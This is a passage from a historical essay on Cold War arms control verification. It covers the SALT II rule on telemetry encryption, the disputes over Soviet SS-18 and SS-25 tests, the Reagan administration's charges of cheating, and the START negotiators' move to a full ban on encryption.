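Vance tried again on 23 December, in a three-hour meeting held mostly without interpreters. He told Gromyko that the 29 July practice would impede verification even under the Soviet wording, and read out part of his instructions. According to Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Gromyko "did not contradict" him. Gromyko said he would recommend the modified text to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

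Gromyko's position had changed considerably in three days. He had accepted an obligation and a place to discuss disputes, and he had not objected to a specific example of a violation. But his silence was weak evidence of an agreement. A minister does not bind his government by saying nothing in a private conversation, and Gromyko's successors could easily deny that he had conceded anything. Vance's own account was the only proof that they had reached an understanding about what the rule meant.

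Time magazine gave the public a simpler version, reporting that the Russians had agreed not to encode data needed for verification. It said disputes over cruise missiles and the length of an accompanying protocol had kept the treaty from being finished that week.

### The tests continue

On 21 December, the day the Geneva talks opened, the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 with encoded telemetry. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a press report, quoted officials who thought the test had jeopardised US ability to verify the planned treaty. The test also complicated efforts to finish the negotiations. The reporter described the text that Vance and Gromyko had just agreed on as ambiguous.

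The reason for the timing is unclear. Soviet leaders may have wanted to show that they did not accept the American interpretation. Or the missile's engineers may have been following a test schedule, using the same equipment as in July, without anyone in Moscow connecting the test to the talks.

The Americans spent the last months of the negotiations trying to specify which kinds of encryption the treaty would prohibit. In April 1979, according to Kaiser, the Soviet Union accepted that it could not encrypt the disputed kind of telemetry from a new or modified missile. That same month it encrypted telemetry from at least one more SS-18 test. John Lofton, a conservative journalist, asked about the test at a White House briefing and said that 29 of the 31 radio channels had been encrypted.

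Carter's officials told Kaiser that the April test had come before the agreement, and that it did not matter anyway because the SS-18 was an old system. One official said that the United States did not care whether the Soviet Union encoded the test data of a missile like that "for the next 10 years".

The rule, as officials described it, protected telemetry from new and modified missiles. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked how the United States would know that a missile was an old one if the Soviet Union encoded the test. The officials replied that the United States could use other listening devices and spy satellites to recognise a familiar missile even with some telemetry in code. This was a good answer for a missile that had not changed, but it was weaker for one that looked the same from outside and had a throw-weight 6 or 7 percent higher, a change that the 5 percent rule was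 supposed to catch.

The official's remark about old missiles also fits poorly with the treaty Carter signed a few weeks later, whose encryption rule does not distinguish between old and new missiles. Several of the treaty's limits applied to existing missiles such as the SS-18, including limits on the number of reentry vehicles and on how light each could be. Sensors near the impact area could probably check some of these without telemetry, so the official may have been right about the practical effect. But it was unwise to suggest in public that a whole class of tests did not matter.

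### The text of the rule

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, together with agreed statements and common understandings about what its articles meant. Article XV bans deliberate concealment. The encryption rule is the Second Common Understanding attached to that article, and the American Presidency Project reproduces the rule in full.

Under the SALT II rule, each side is "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption". However, neither side may deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

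This rule was more explicit than SALT I because it names telemetry and encryption, and another understanding confirms that the concealment ban covers missile tests. The rule gives encryption as an example of how a country might deny information, so the Soviet Union could no longer argue that encryption could never be a violation. By signing, it accepted in writing the point that Vance had failed to get Gromyko to state aloud.

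But the rule depends on the word "impedes", which the text doesn't define. It could mean making verification impossible, or only making it slower or less certain. The rule doesn't name any channels or missiles, or mention the 29 July test. According to the Washington Post, the American negotiators conceded at the time that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call".

There was no satisfactory arbiter to make that judgment. Gromyko had suggested the Standing Consultative Commission, but its only members were the two governments, so neither could outvote the other. Milburn and Watman noted that no impartial judge had compulsory jurisdiction over them. In practice the United States would decide whether Soviet encryption impeded American verification, the Soviet Union would decide whether to agree, and the dispute would probably go no further.

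Proving a violation would have been difficult even with a judge. If the United States complained that a Soviet test had hidden the fuel flow, it could not show directly that an encrypted channel carried that measurement, because it could not read the channel. According to an official who spoke to Robinson, the Soviet Union used a one-time code, in which the key is never reused, making it practically impossible to break. If earlier tests of the same missile had been uncoded, American analysts could at least say which familiar line had disappeared, but for an entirely new missile they would have no earlier tests to compare.

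They would then have to show that the missing channel mattered. The Soviet side could reply that American radars and satellites were surely good enough to estimate throw-weight without it. To answer, the United States would have to explain what its radars and satellites could not do. Its negotiators had avoided saying "telemetry" for years to prevent this kind of disclosure.

The same secrecy could make the rule hard to follow even for a Soviet government that wanted to comply. Whether encrypting a channel impeded American verification depended on what other information the Americans had. The better the American sensors were, the more the Soviet Union could encrypt without breaking the rule. But Soviet engineers did not know how good those sensors were, so they could only guess which channels to leave unencrypted.

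The word "deliberate" gave the testing side another defence. The treaty defines deliberate concealment as measures taken deliberately to hinder or impede verification. A government that encrypted a test to hide a faulty warhead could claim that it did not intend to hinder verification, and the claim might be true. The encryption rule refers to "deliberate denial", which is easier to establish because encrypting a signal is always intentional. However, the rule also invokes the broader concealment ban, so a lawyer could argue for either reading.

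Milburn and Watman thought the United States did not need evidence that would satisfy a court. A reasonable suspicion was enough to raise the matter in the commission, and the Soviet reply would be informative because an innocent government would have good reason to clear up the doubt. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the United States could threaten to relax its own restraint in the same area. This is sensible advice for a government deciding how to protect itself, but it is less helpful to one that has to convince its allies, or a divided Senate, that the other side has broken a treaty.

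It was also unclear whether the treaty allowed encapsulation. Robinson described a Soviet "tape bucket", a capsule of recordings from part of a missile's flight that the missile would drop by parachute. American officials believed the Soviet Union might already have tested one, and Robinson wrote in April 1979 that the draft treaty did not specifically prohibit it. The signed rule mentions encryption only as an example of denying telemetry, so it can reasonably be read to cover tape recordings too. But the rule also lets the parties choose their methods of "transmitting" information, and a missile that records its measurements may transmit nothing.

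### A total ban and the "Catch 22"

A total ban on encoding would have avoided most of these difficulties. A listener can usually tell that a signal is in code without being able to read it, so the United States could have reported a violation without knowing what the signal contained or revealing what its analysts needed. The two sides would not have had to agree on which channels were relevant. The ban would also have needed to cover encapsulation, as the White House committee had recognised in 1977.

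A total ban on encryption would have required both countries to broadcast all their telemetry in the clear, including data on how accurate their missiles were and what was going wrong with them. The Soviet government had little reason to accept this, and the American negotiators did not expect it to. The ban would also have gone well beyond what was needed to verify the treaty. But any narrower rule required someone to separate the relevant channels from the rest, and the official who spoke to Robinson could not see how the United States would do this once the channels were encrypted.

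The bluntest criticism came from Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, identified in the notes to Vance's telegram of April 1978 as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's representative at the Geneva negotiations. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he said that the United States had accepted a "Catch 22" in December 1978. He said the Soviet side promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include the provisions the Americans wanted. Rowny, the participant who remembered the American position as a complete ban, considered the compromise meaningless.

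He was right that the two negotiations were connected. Whenever the Americans dropped a feature from the definition of a new missile, the Soviet Union could hide the telemetry on that feature. Guidance is the clearest example. An American negotiator who gave up a limit in one working group may not have noticed that he was also giving up access to some telemetry.

"Meaningless" is too strong, because the final treaty did restrict launch-weight, throw-weight, the number of reentry vehicles and their minimum weights, and the telemetry channels relevant to those limits are among the most informative that a missile sends. An analyst who could still read acceleration and fuel flow would have most of the data needed to estimate throw-weight. By the end of 1978, Rowny had decided that he could not support the treaty as it was taking shape. He objected to much in it besides encryption, including the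 heavy missiles that only the Soviet side could keep.

Carter's officials gave a more favourable account of the same bargain. They told Kaiser that the Soviet Union had agreed not to encode any signals relevant to verifying the treaty, and that its acceptance of the American position on new and modified missiles was "what matters". The underlying disagreement was about whether the Soviet Union would interpret "relevant" as the Americans did. Nothing in the text could settle that in advance, and the encoded tests of December and April gave little reason for confidence.

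### The Iranian stations and the Senate

While the negotiators were finishing the rule, the United States lost its two listening stations in Iran to the revolution. This was a separate problem from encryption, because those stations could no longer collect even unencrypted signals. But it made the remaining sources more important, and it happened just as the administration was about to ask the Senate to approve the treaty.

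Robinson reported that the administration planned to use U-2 aircraft with new antennas as a temporary replacement, flying them from Pakistan along the Soviet Union's southern border. But access to the Pakistani bases came into doubt in the same weeks, when the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan for trying to acquire uranium enrichment equipment. An official also told Robinson that the aircraft's antennas were much less sensitive than a ground station's, and that the crews would need to know well in advance when a test was coming.

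Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency and was campaigning against SALT II, told a meeting of treaty opponents that the administration's claims about verification amounted to "fraud". He said the Iranian stations had kept a 24-hour watch and had alerted the satellites and the aircraft in Alaska that observed the end of each flight. He thought the Caucasus mountains would block reception from Turkey and new satellites would not provide the necessary evidence until the treaty was about to expire. He did not discuss how much the existing satellites could intercept, but his point about early warning was serious because the aircraft and ships depended on it.

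Supporters claimed only that verification was "adequate", meaning that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to endanger it. Milburn and Watman tried to quantify this. A secret new weapon would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the Soviet Union would have about a 6 percent chance of hiding all four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

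The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, but a government able to hide a weapon's development might also be better than average at hiding its production. More importantly, the calculation concerns a secret weapon. Even if a modified missile went through every stage in full view, the United States might be unable to tell whether its throw-weight had grown by 4 percent or 7 percent.

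In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings, published as *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, said that he had withheld judgment on the treaty at the Vienna summit partly because of the loss of the stations. After intelligence briefings in Washington, he was satisfied that the Soviet Union could not commit a militarily significant violation without being detected.

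Turner had discussed the details with the senators in closed session. On 1 August 1979 he sent them a short letter that they could publish. He wrote that American intelligence could monitor most of the treaty's provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviet Union "cannot gain a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". It could not monitor a few provisions that confidently, but he expected the Soviet leaders to decide that cheating on them was not worth the risk.

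The letter was milder than the warning Turner had reportedly threatened in December, although he had not obtained a total ban. The compromise with Gromyko may have reassured him, or he may have kept his doubts for the closed sessions. He did not name the provisions that were hard to monitor, but the 5 percent limit on throw-weight was probably one of them, since the difference between a permitted 4 percent and a forbidden 6 percent would be very hard to measure. That difference would give neither side a substantial strategic advantage, which was reassuring for someone worried about a surprise in the military balance. But a limit that precise could produce accusations that neither side could prove or disprove.

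Alexander Haig, who had just retired as NATO's supreme commander, was not persuaded. He had told another committee that verification was one of the treaty's flaws. When Frank Church, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked him about it, he mentioned the treaty's data base and the recent losses in intelligence collection, and otherwise deferred to the experts. He urged the Senate to delay ratification until it had dealt with the flaws.

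The treaty's supporters reasonably asked critics of the encryption rule what would happen without it. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged the difficulties of verification but testified that SALT II would provide "important assistance" with it. John McCloy, a former arms control official, pointed out that American intelligence collection depended substantially on Soviet cooperation. If the Senate rejected the treaty, the Soviet Union would have no SALT II obligation to leave any channel unencrypted, and the United States would still want to know what Soviet missiles could do. A vague rule might therefore be better than none, as long as senators did not expect it to guarantee readable telemetry.

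Approval was in doubt for many other reasons, including the size of the Soviet missile force. Around the turn of the year, before the treaty was finished, Time reported that the administration counted 29 senators as opposed or leaning that way, five short of the number needed to block it. Carter sent SALT II to the Senate on 22 June 1979. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that he asked the majority leader to delay the floor debate on 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

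## 1979 to 1986: Soviet encryption and the charge of cheating

SALT II was never ratified, but both governments said they would observe it, including its rule on encryption. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union encrypted more of its telemetry, particularly from new missiles, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused it of breaking the rule. When Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, the Americans would not tell them.

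### The status of an unratified treaty

International law requires a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty only to avoid acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, and that duty ends once a signatory makes clear that it will not ratify. The administration applied this rule in its compliance report of January 1984, summarised in a fact sheet from the Reagan Library (1984). It concluded that the Soviet Union had a legal obligation under SALT II until 1981, when the United States announced that it did not intend to ratify. After that, the commitment was only political. The United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and the Soviet government said that it too would abide by the terms.

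If one side broke a political commitment, the other could do little except stop observing the limits itself. The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests was also unratified, but neither country had said it would stay that way, so in the fact sheet the administration still counted Soviet breaches of it as violations of a legal obligation.

The administration applied the rule to encryption without arguing, in its published findings, that encryption threatened SALT II's purpose. It needed that argument to find that encryption was illegal before 1981, because a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose is narrower than a duty to obey each clause. The argument is easy to make, since a treaty that nobody can verify is unlikely to restrain anyone for long.

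The United States was also poorly placed to demand strict compliance. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that senior administration officials, including Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, wanted to abandon SALT II. Officials spent so long debating whether to uphold the treaties and keep using the treaty commission that they postponed its March 1981 session to 27 May.

### More encryption, on newer missiles

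The Soviet Union sharply increased its encryption around 1981, according to the Washington Post. By May of that year, the Americans wanted to bring up the encrypted tests of the SS-NX-20, a new submarine-launched missile. In October 1982 the Soviet Union first flew the SS-24, an ICBM with ten warheads, and in February 1983 it began testing the smaller, single-warhead SS-25 from Plesetsk in northern Russia. American officials told the Post that encryption was most extensive on the SS-25.

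Critics of Soviet conduct claimed that nearly all the data from some missile tests was encrypted. *Violating SALT* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, put the encrypted share of SS-25 test data at more than 90 percent. A list of alleged violations that Senator James McClure entered in the Congressional Record that February gave a figure of "95 to 100%" for several missiles, including a version of the SS-18.

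These percentages are weak evidence of whether the encryption broke the rule. If a missile has 40 telemetry channels, its engineers could encrypt 38 of them and still leave acceleration and fuel flow, the most useful ones for estimating throw-weight, unencrypted. They could also seriously harm verification by encrypting only those two.

Ralph Earle, the former American negotiator, offered a political explanation for the timing. His "subjective view" was that the Soviet Union raised its encryption levels when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty and would only refrain from undercutting it.

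Earle's explanation fits the date, but several new missiles also reached flight testing in these years, and engineers have the most to hide when a design is new. The administration's finding of a violation before 1981 also implies that objectionable encryption began before the United States declared its intentions, so Earle's theory could explain the increase in encryption but not its start.

### What the compliance reports found

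The administration sent its own compliance reports to Congress in January 1984, February 1985 and December 1985, and expressed its findings with varying degrees of certainty. In the first report, it found that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the treaty on missile defences with a radar in Siberia, and was "likely" to have exceeded the limit on underground nuclear tests. It called Soviet encryption a violation without any such qualifier, and described the encryption of telemetry on new missiles as "an example of deliberate impeding of verification of compliance".

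The public report of February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985) reaffirmed this. *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985), a secret directive Reagan issued the same week, gives the findings in more detail. The table compares the directive's judgments with the previous year's.

| Charge | January 1984 | February 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption impedes verification | Violation of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment afterwards | Reaffirmed |
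| The SS-25 is a second new type of ICBM | "Probable violation", on evidence that was "somewhat ambiguous" | Violation, on "convincing evidence" from two years of tests |
| The SS-25's reentry vehicle is too small a share of its throw-weight | Would be a violation if the missile counted as an existing type, judging by one test | Reaffirmed |

Read literally, both versions of the encryption finding leave out 1981 itself, the year of the reported surge. This was probably careless drafting.

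Reagan's covering letter of January 1984 was firmer than the findings behind it. He told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating two provisions of SALT II, on telemetry encryption and on ICBM modernisation. The modernisation provision must be the rule on the reentry vehicle's share of throw-weight, because the letter lists the limit on new types separately, as probably violated. But the reentry vehicle finding was conditional, and the administration had usable data from only one test.

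In December 1985 the administration added the deployment of the SS-25 to its charges and said the missile's throw-weight exceeded that of the older SS-13 by more than 5 percent.

### The SS-25 and the SS-13

The Soviet Union had declared the SS-24 as the one new type of light ICBM that SALT II allowed. It described the SS-25 as a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. Everard, drawing on a study by Gloria Duffy and colleagues at Stanford University, explains that the SS-25 did not have to be related to the SS-13 in engineering terms, as long as it stayed within the treaty's margins.

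The American objection was mainly about throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, according to the Post. Everard says the administration put the difference at around 90 percent. If both estimates assumed the same throw-weight for the SS-13, their figures for the SS-25 differ by more than a quarter, far more than the rule's 5 percent margin.

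Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, replied at a press conference on 4 June 1986. He said that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the old missile, the SS-13, and overestimated that of the new one, the SS-25. As Everard explains it, Akhromeyev disputed what the Americans had counted, not their measurements. They had left out the SS-13's equipment for penetrating missile defences and a device for guiding its warhead. For the SS-25, they had included a package of instruments that the missile carried only in tests.

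The text of SALT II gives this reply some support. Its definition of throw-weight includes aiming devices and penetration aids but does not list test instruments, so a guidance device for the SS-13's warhead could count toward throw-weight, as would any decoys.

But a missile that can lift a package of instruments can lift a heavier warhead once engineers remove the instruments. The treaty limited throw-weight to restrict this capacity. If instruments did not count toward throw-weight, a government could test a more powerful missile and describe the extra weight as test equipment.

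Readable telemetry would not have settled this part of the dispute. An analyst could use it to estimate the total weight a missile carried, but not how that weight was divided between warhead and instruments. For that, the Americans needed figures from the Soviets, who had volunteered none. The Americans had never detected the penetration aids that the SS-13 supposedly carried.

The Americans did not fully explain their own throw-weight calculations either. Staff at the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, concluded that the administration's case would "remain weak" until officials justified counting the instruments in the SS-25's throw-weight while leaving some devices out of the SS-13's.

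### The reentry vehicle's share

The administration argued that the SS-25 was a new type of ICBM and exceeded SALT II's limit on new types. As a fallback, it argued that even if the missile was a version of the SS-13, its reentry vehicle was too light. For existing types of ICBM with a bus, the treaty required a single reentry vehicle to make up at least half of the throw-weight.

According to Everard, the administration put the reentry vehicle at about 45 percent of the throw-weight, very close to the 50 percent minimum. Suppose the analysts estimated the total at 1,000 kg and the reentry vehicle at 450 kg. If they had overestimated the total by 100 kg, or if 100 kg of it was test instruments that should not count, the true share would be 50 percent and there would be no violation.

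Duffy also doubted that the missile could easily have carried a second warhead. Two reentry vehicles of that size would have left only 10 to 15 percent of the throw-weight for the bus that releases them, and she thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union had a bus that light.

### Measurement error

Errors of that size could not explain the main charge. If the SS-25's throw-weight was really only 5 percent greater than the SS-13's, and the Americans estimated 50 percent, then either the SS-25's true throw-weight was 30 percent below their estimate, or their estimates for the two missiles were wrong in opposite directions by about 18 percent each. If the Americans' figure was 90 percent, both estimates would have had to be wrong by about 29 percent.

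How likely this was depends on the quality of the data, which is still secret. If, for illustration, the random error in each estimate was typically 10 percent, two missiles that differed by exactly the treaty's limit would appear to differ by 50 percent or more about once in 170 comparisons. With a typical error of 15 percent, this would happen about once in 20.

Duffy's group similarly concluded that there was a small chance the SS-25 was within the limit. They took the phrase "convincing evidence" as a sign that the administration was confident the difference was real. A calculation like this covers only random errors. The contractors who overestimated the SS-8's warhead sixfold had made a wrong assumption about its shape, which averaging would not have corrected.

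### The throw-weights Moscow later declared

Better evidence came with START, under which the two governments exchanged data on their missiles as of September 1990. The Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25. According to the official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the parties treated the initial figures for existing types as "agreed" and recorded them to the nearest 50 kg.

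On these figures, the SS-25's throw-weight was 67 percent greater than the SS-13's, or between 56 and 78 percent greater allowing for rounding. This is between the two American estimates and far above 5 percent.

However, START defined throw-weight differently. Its *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* uses the greatest weight that a missile of a given type has demonstrated in a flight test. If the final stage releases reentry vehicles, the figure includes that whole stage and the propellant left in it at the first release. Otherwise, the figure is the weight of the final stage's payload. The protocol makes no exception for test instruments, so the 1,000 kg could include the package that Akhromeyev wanted to leave out.

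Published figures for the American Peacekeeper missile suggest how much definitions can matter. START data for 2005 from the Acronym Institute list 50 Peacekeepers with a combined throw-weight of 197.5 metric tons, or 3,950 kg each. A Congressional Budget Office (CBO) table from October 1991, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives 3,600 kg. The figures differ by almost 10 percent even though the United States built the missile, though some of the gap may be due to rough estimates. The CBO table also gives 1,400 kg for the SS-25, 40 percent more than the Soviet declaration, so Akhromeyev may have had a point about American overestimates.

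But the difference in definition would have to be very large for the Soviet claim to hold. To stay within 5 percent of the SS-13's 600 kg, the SS-25 could have a throw-weight of no more than 630 kg. The Soviet Union itself supplied the 600 kg figure, which presumably included whatever penetration aids and guidance device the SS-13 had carried in tests. The SS-25's instruments would then have had to weigh 370 kg, more than a third of everything it was carrying. If the SS-13 figure did leave something out, both missiles' figures could be corrected, but each correction would still have to be about 180 kg.

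The SS-25 was therefore probably a new type under SALT II, as the Americans said. The charge about its reentry vehicle is much less certain, because a modest weight of instruments would be enough to disprove it.

The breach may not have mattered much militarily. Duffy argued that very little of the SS-25's strategic importance came from the extra throw-weight. The missile mattered mainly because it could move by truck, which made it harder to destroy than one in a silo.

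### "Which channels do you need?"

The two governments took these disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the options and draft instructions that American agencies prepared for the session beginning on 9 October 1985. The agencies were badly divided on most of the disputed topics, but they agreed about encryption.

According to the document, the United States had asked the Soviet Union to stop encrypting telemetry altogether, or at least to return to its practices when the treaty was signed. The Soviets had asked the Americans to specify which channels they needed for verification. The United States had so far been "unwilling to provide those parameters".

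The Soviet question was a natural one, since only the Americans knew what impeded their verification.

But naming a channel carried the same risk that had kept American negotiators from mentioning telemetry in the 1970s. Soviet engineers would learn that American analysts could identify the channel without the key, and that the Americans had no other sensor good enough to replace it. Everard points out that this would have helped the Soviet Union design around the American collection system. For example, engineers could have left the named channel unencrypted but changed the sensor or its calibration to make the readings less useful to foreign analysts.

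The Americans could have hidden their weaknesses by asking for more channels than they needed, but a longer list would have been harder to defend. Soviet officials could reasonably ask what each channel had to do with the treaty.

Still, part of the answer was already public. An American official had told a reporter in 1979 how much depended on fuel flow, and any Soviet rocket engineer would have known that acceleration mattered too. The United States might have named the physical quantities it needed and let the Soviet side work out which channels carried them. That would have kept secret which channels American analysts could identify, though it would have revealed what information other American sensors could not supply. In 1990 White House staff were considering a related question for START, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990).

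Because the United States refused to answer, Soviet officials could keep insisting, in public and in diplomatic exchanges, that SALT II permitted their encryption. If the United States had named five telemetry channels and the Soviet Union had gone on encrypting them, the violation would have been hard to deny. Soviet officials may have asked the question because they wanted to comply or because they wanted to learn about American intelligence, and the Americans could not find out which without taking the risk of answering.

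American negotiators tried to avoid this problem by asking for a return to the practices of June 1979. They could say that their experts had carefully evaluated those practices and compared them with what the United States needed to monitor, without saying which channels had been useful. But 1979 was an awkward baseline, because in the eleven months before the signing the Soviet Union had encrypted telemetry from at least three SS-18 tests, including the July 1978 test to which Vance had objected. Perhaps for this reason, the instructions also refer to "pre-1979 practices", which is a different request. The practices of 1979 also could not show which channels should be unencrypted on the SS-25, which had not flown by then.

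William Casey, the director of the CIA, wanted the delegation to tell the Soviets clearly that the encryption had to stop if existing agreements were to survive. He also wanted the issue handled in a "low-key" way. According to a note in the document, these two wishes were compatible.

The delegation's instructions on the SS-25 left even less to discuss. It was to repeat the American finding, describe the violation as irreversible because the Soviet Union could not unlearn what the tests had taught it, and then drop the matter. These instructions did not include asking how much the test instruments weighed.

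The administration also withheld some of its accusations from the public to protect intelligence sources. The White House directive of February 1985 put its finding on the throw-weight of a submarine-launched missile in a separate annex. By September the agencies had still not agreed whether to raise it in the commission. Gertz (1986) reported that the administration had left this violation out of its public report of December 1985 because detecting it had involved sensitive equipment. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the accusation was sound.

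### Plain violation or vague rule?

Many conservatives thought the violation was obvious. The Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union had encrypted the SS-25's data specifically to stop the United States from verifying that it was a new missile, and that this breached the letter as well as the spirit of its agreements. The foundation also cited press reports, which it said officials had confirmed, that the Soviet Union had been jamming the American satellites that monitored its missile tests. The jamming reportedly began in 1983 and coincided with the tests.

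If those reports were true, the jamming was a clearer breach than the encryption, because the treaties directly prohibited interference with the other side's national technical means. But the White House directive of February 1985 does not list jamming by name among its nineteen judgments. Reagan did order a further study, through intelligence channels, of the "denial of data impeding verification", which may have covered jamming.

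The two main American accusations were in some tension. The more the administration emphasised that encryption had prevented verification, the harder it was to explain how it could have convincing evidence about the SS-25's throw-weight. Soviet officials could argue that the United States had evidently verified the missile well enough to complain about it. The charges are difficult to reconcile unless "impedes" covers making verification slower or less certain, and SALT II left that question open.

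Reagan administration officials conceded to the Post, as Carter's negotiators had, that applying the rule was a "judgment call". In the instructions for the treaty commission, the agencies complained that the Soviet Union could interpret SALT II in ways that "change the rules in the middle of the game". They called this a major shortcoming of the treaty and contrary to the spirit in which the United States had signed it. The criticism is reasonable, but it fits poorly with a finding that the Soviet Union had simply broken the rule, because if the wording allowed Moscow to change its practices, the wording was at least partly at fault.

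George Shultz, the secretary of state, made a similar admission about the SS-25. He said in a television interview that there were questions about whether the missile fitted the treaty's language "in a purely technical sense", as a lawyer might interpret it. Duffy's group thought both governments had a reasonable case, because a literal reading of the treaty and a common-sense view of its purpose led to opposite conclusions. The group was writing before the Soviet Union declared its missiles' throw-weights, which make the literal case look weaker.

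The critics were probably right that the Soviet Union was encrypting data relevant to the treaty. If it encrypted more than 90 percent of the data from a missile whose throw-weight was in dispute, it is hard to believe that none of the hidden channels mattered. But the United States could not prove this to doubters without naming the channels.

### The decision of May 1986

For a while the United States kept to the SALT II limits despite its accusations against the Soviet Union. In June 1985 a new Trident submarine was about to push the number of American multiple-warhead missiles above one of the treaty's ceilings. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* recounts that Reagan decided to stay within the ceiling but ordered the Pentagon to study proportionate responses to Soviet violations. The Soviet Union had already told the treaty commission that it had deployed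 18 SS-25 launchers.

SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both countries had ratified it. In May 1986 Reagan concluded that the Soviet Union had made no real progress in correcting its violations, and announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the treaty's limits. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* later reviewed this conclusion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists encryption among the reasons for the decision, along with the SS-25 and an excessive number of missiles and bombers. On 1 June Weinberger said that the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s and called each one a violation.

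The announcement "enraged the Kremlin", according to *Gorbachev offers missile cut for curbed space research* (1986), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The Soviet government proposed a meeting to discuss it. An American official told the Associated Press that the United States would meet in Geneva on 22 July if it could also raise other issues (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The United States had recently complained that the Soviet Union was refusing to meet about alleged Soviet violations.

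Reagan's decision also weakened the American claim to readable telemetry. The United States had promised to respect SALT II only while the Soviet Union did the same, and it could hardly expect Soviet engineers to keep following the encryption rule after Washington had abandoned the limits the rule was meant to verify.

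## 1982 to 1991: why START's negotiators chose disclosure

The START negotiations opened in Geneva on 29 June 1982, while the two governments were still arguing about SALT II, and lasted nine years and a month. At the closing session, the American negotiator, Linton Brooks, recalled that the treaty had grown from a 59-page first draft to more than 600 pages (State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, 1991). By then both sides had replaced SALT II's conditional rule with a ban on encrypting telemetry in almost all tests, and had agreed to exchange telemetry recordings.

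Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, settled the principle when they met in Washington in December 1987. In a joint statement (Reagan Library, 1987), they told their negotiators to include in START "a ban on telemetry encryption" and full access to all the telemetry that missiles broadcast in flight. American delegates to the treaty commission had asked for an end to encryption in 1985, without success. With a ban, the Americans also no longer had to answer the Soviet question about which channels they needed.

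Working out the details took another three and a half years.

### A limit on total throw-weight

SALT II restricted throw-weight one missile type at a time. For START, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that the total throw-weight of Soviet ballistic missiles would be cut by about 50 percent and that neither side would exceed the new level afterwards. According to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, Soviet negotiators feared that a deep cut would force them to give up too many heavy missiles, whose number the treaty was already going to halve.

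To check a limit on total throw-weight, a government needs to know the throw-weight of every type of missile in service and how many of each are deployed. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union could claim that a test had no bearing on any limit, and Carter's officials had come close to conceding this about the SS-18. That claim is much harder to make when every deployed type counts towards the total.

Errors also add up across missiles. If American analysts underestimated the throw-weight of every Soviet missile by 10 percent, the Soviet Union could have 4,000 tons while appearing to be at the limit of 3,600. The extra 400 tons would equal the throw-weight of a hundred missiles like the one in the invented example.

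The two sides planned to declare their missiles' throw-weights, but the Americans did not want to take the Soviet figures on trust. In the State Department's *National Security Directive 50* (1990), President George H. W. Bush said the United States would agree to the size of the cut only if the Soviet declarations were acceptable. The United States could judge them only against its own estimates, which relied heavily on telemetry. By December 1990 the Americans were offering to limit throw-weight to 54 percent of the Soviet total. If the final ceiling of 3,600 tons came from that formula, Soviet missiles had a combined throw-weight of about 6,700 tons.

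American negotiators also wanted throw-weight to help determine how many warheads a future missile would count as carrying. Otherwise a government could test a powerful missile with a few warheads and add more later. Under the formula in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990), the count had to be at least 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down. A missile that can lift 4,000 kg and has flown with 190 kg reentry vehicles would count as carrying at least eight warheads (1,600 / 190 = 8.4). If analysts mistakenly accepted a throw-weight of 3,600 kg for that missile, the minimum would fall to seven, and the count could be one warhead too low for every missile of that type.

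All this made telemetry more important. A rule requiring full access was easy to enforce, but it also produced a good deal of excess information.

### Why the Soviet government accepted openness

Two days before the joint statement, Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, describes it as the first treaty to provide for a full exchange of data on such weapons and reliable verification of their destruction. For START, the two leaders then accepted short-notice inspections and permanent monitoring at the gates of important missile factories. After agreeing to this, the Soviet Union could hardly object to foreign scrutiny on principle. But telemetry reveals much more about how a missile performs than inspections at a factory gate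 do, so the Soviet Union still had performance data to protect.

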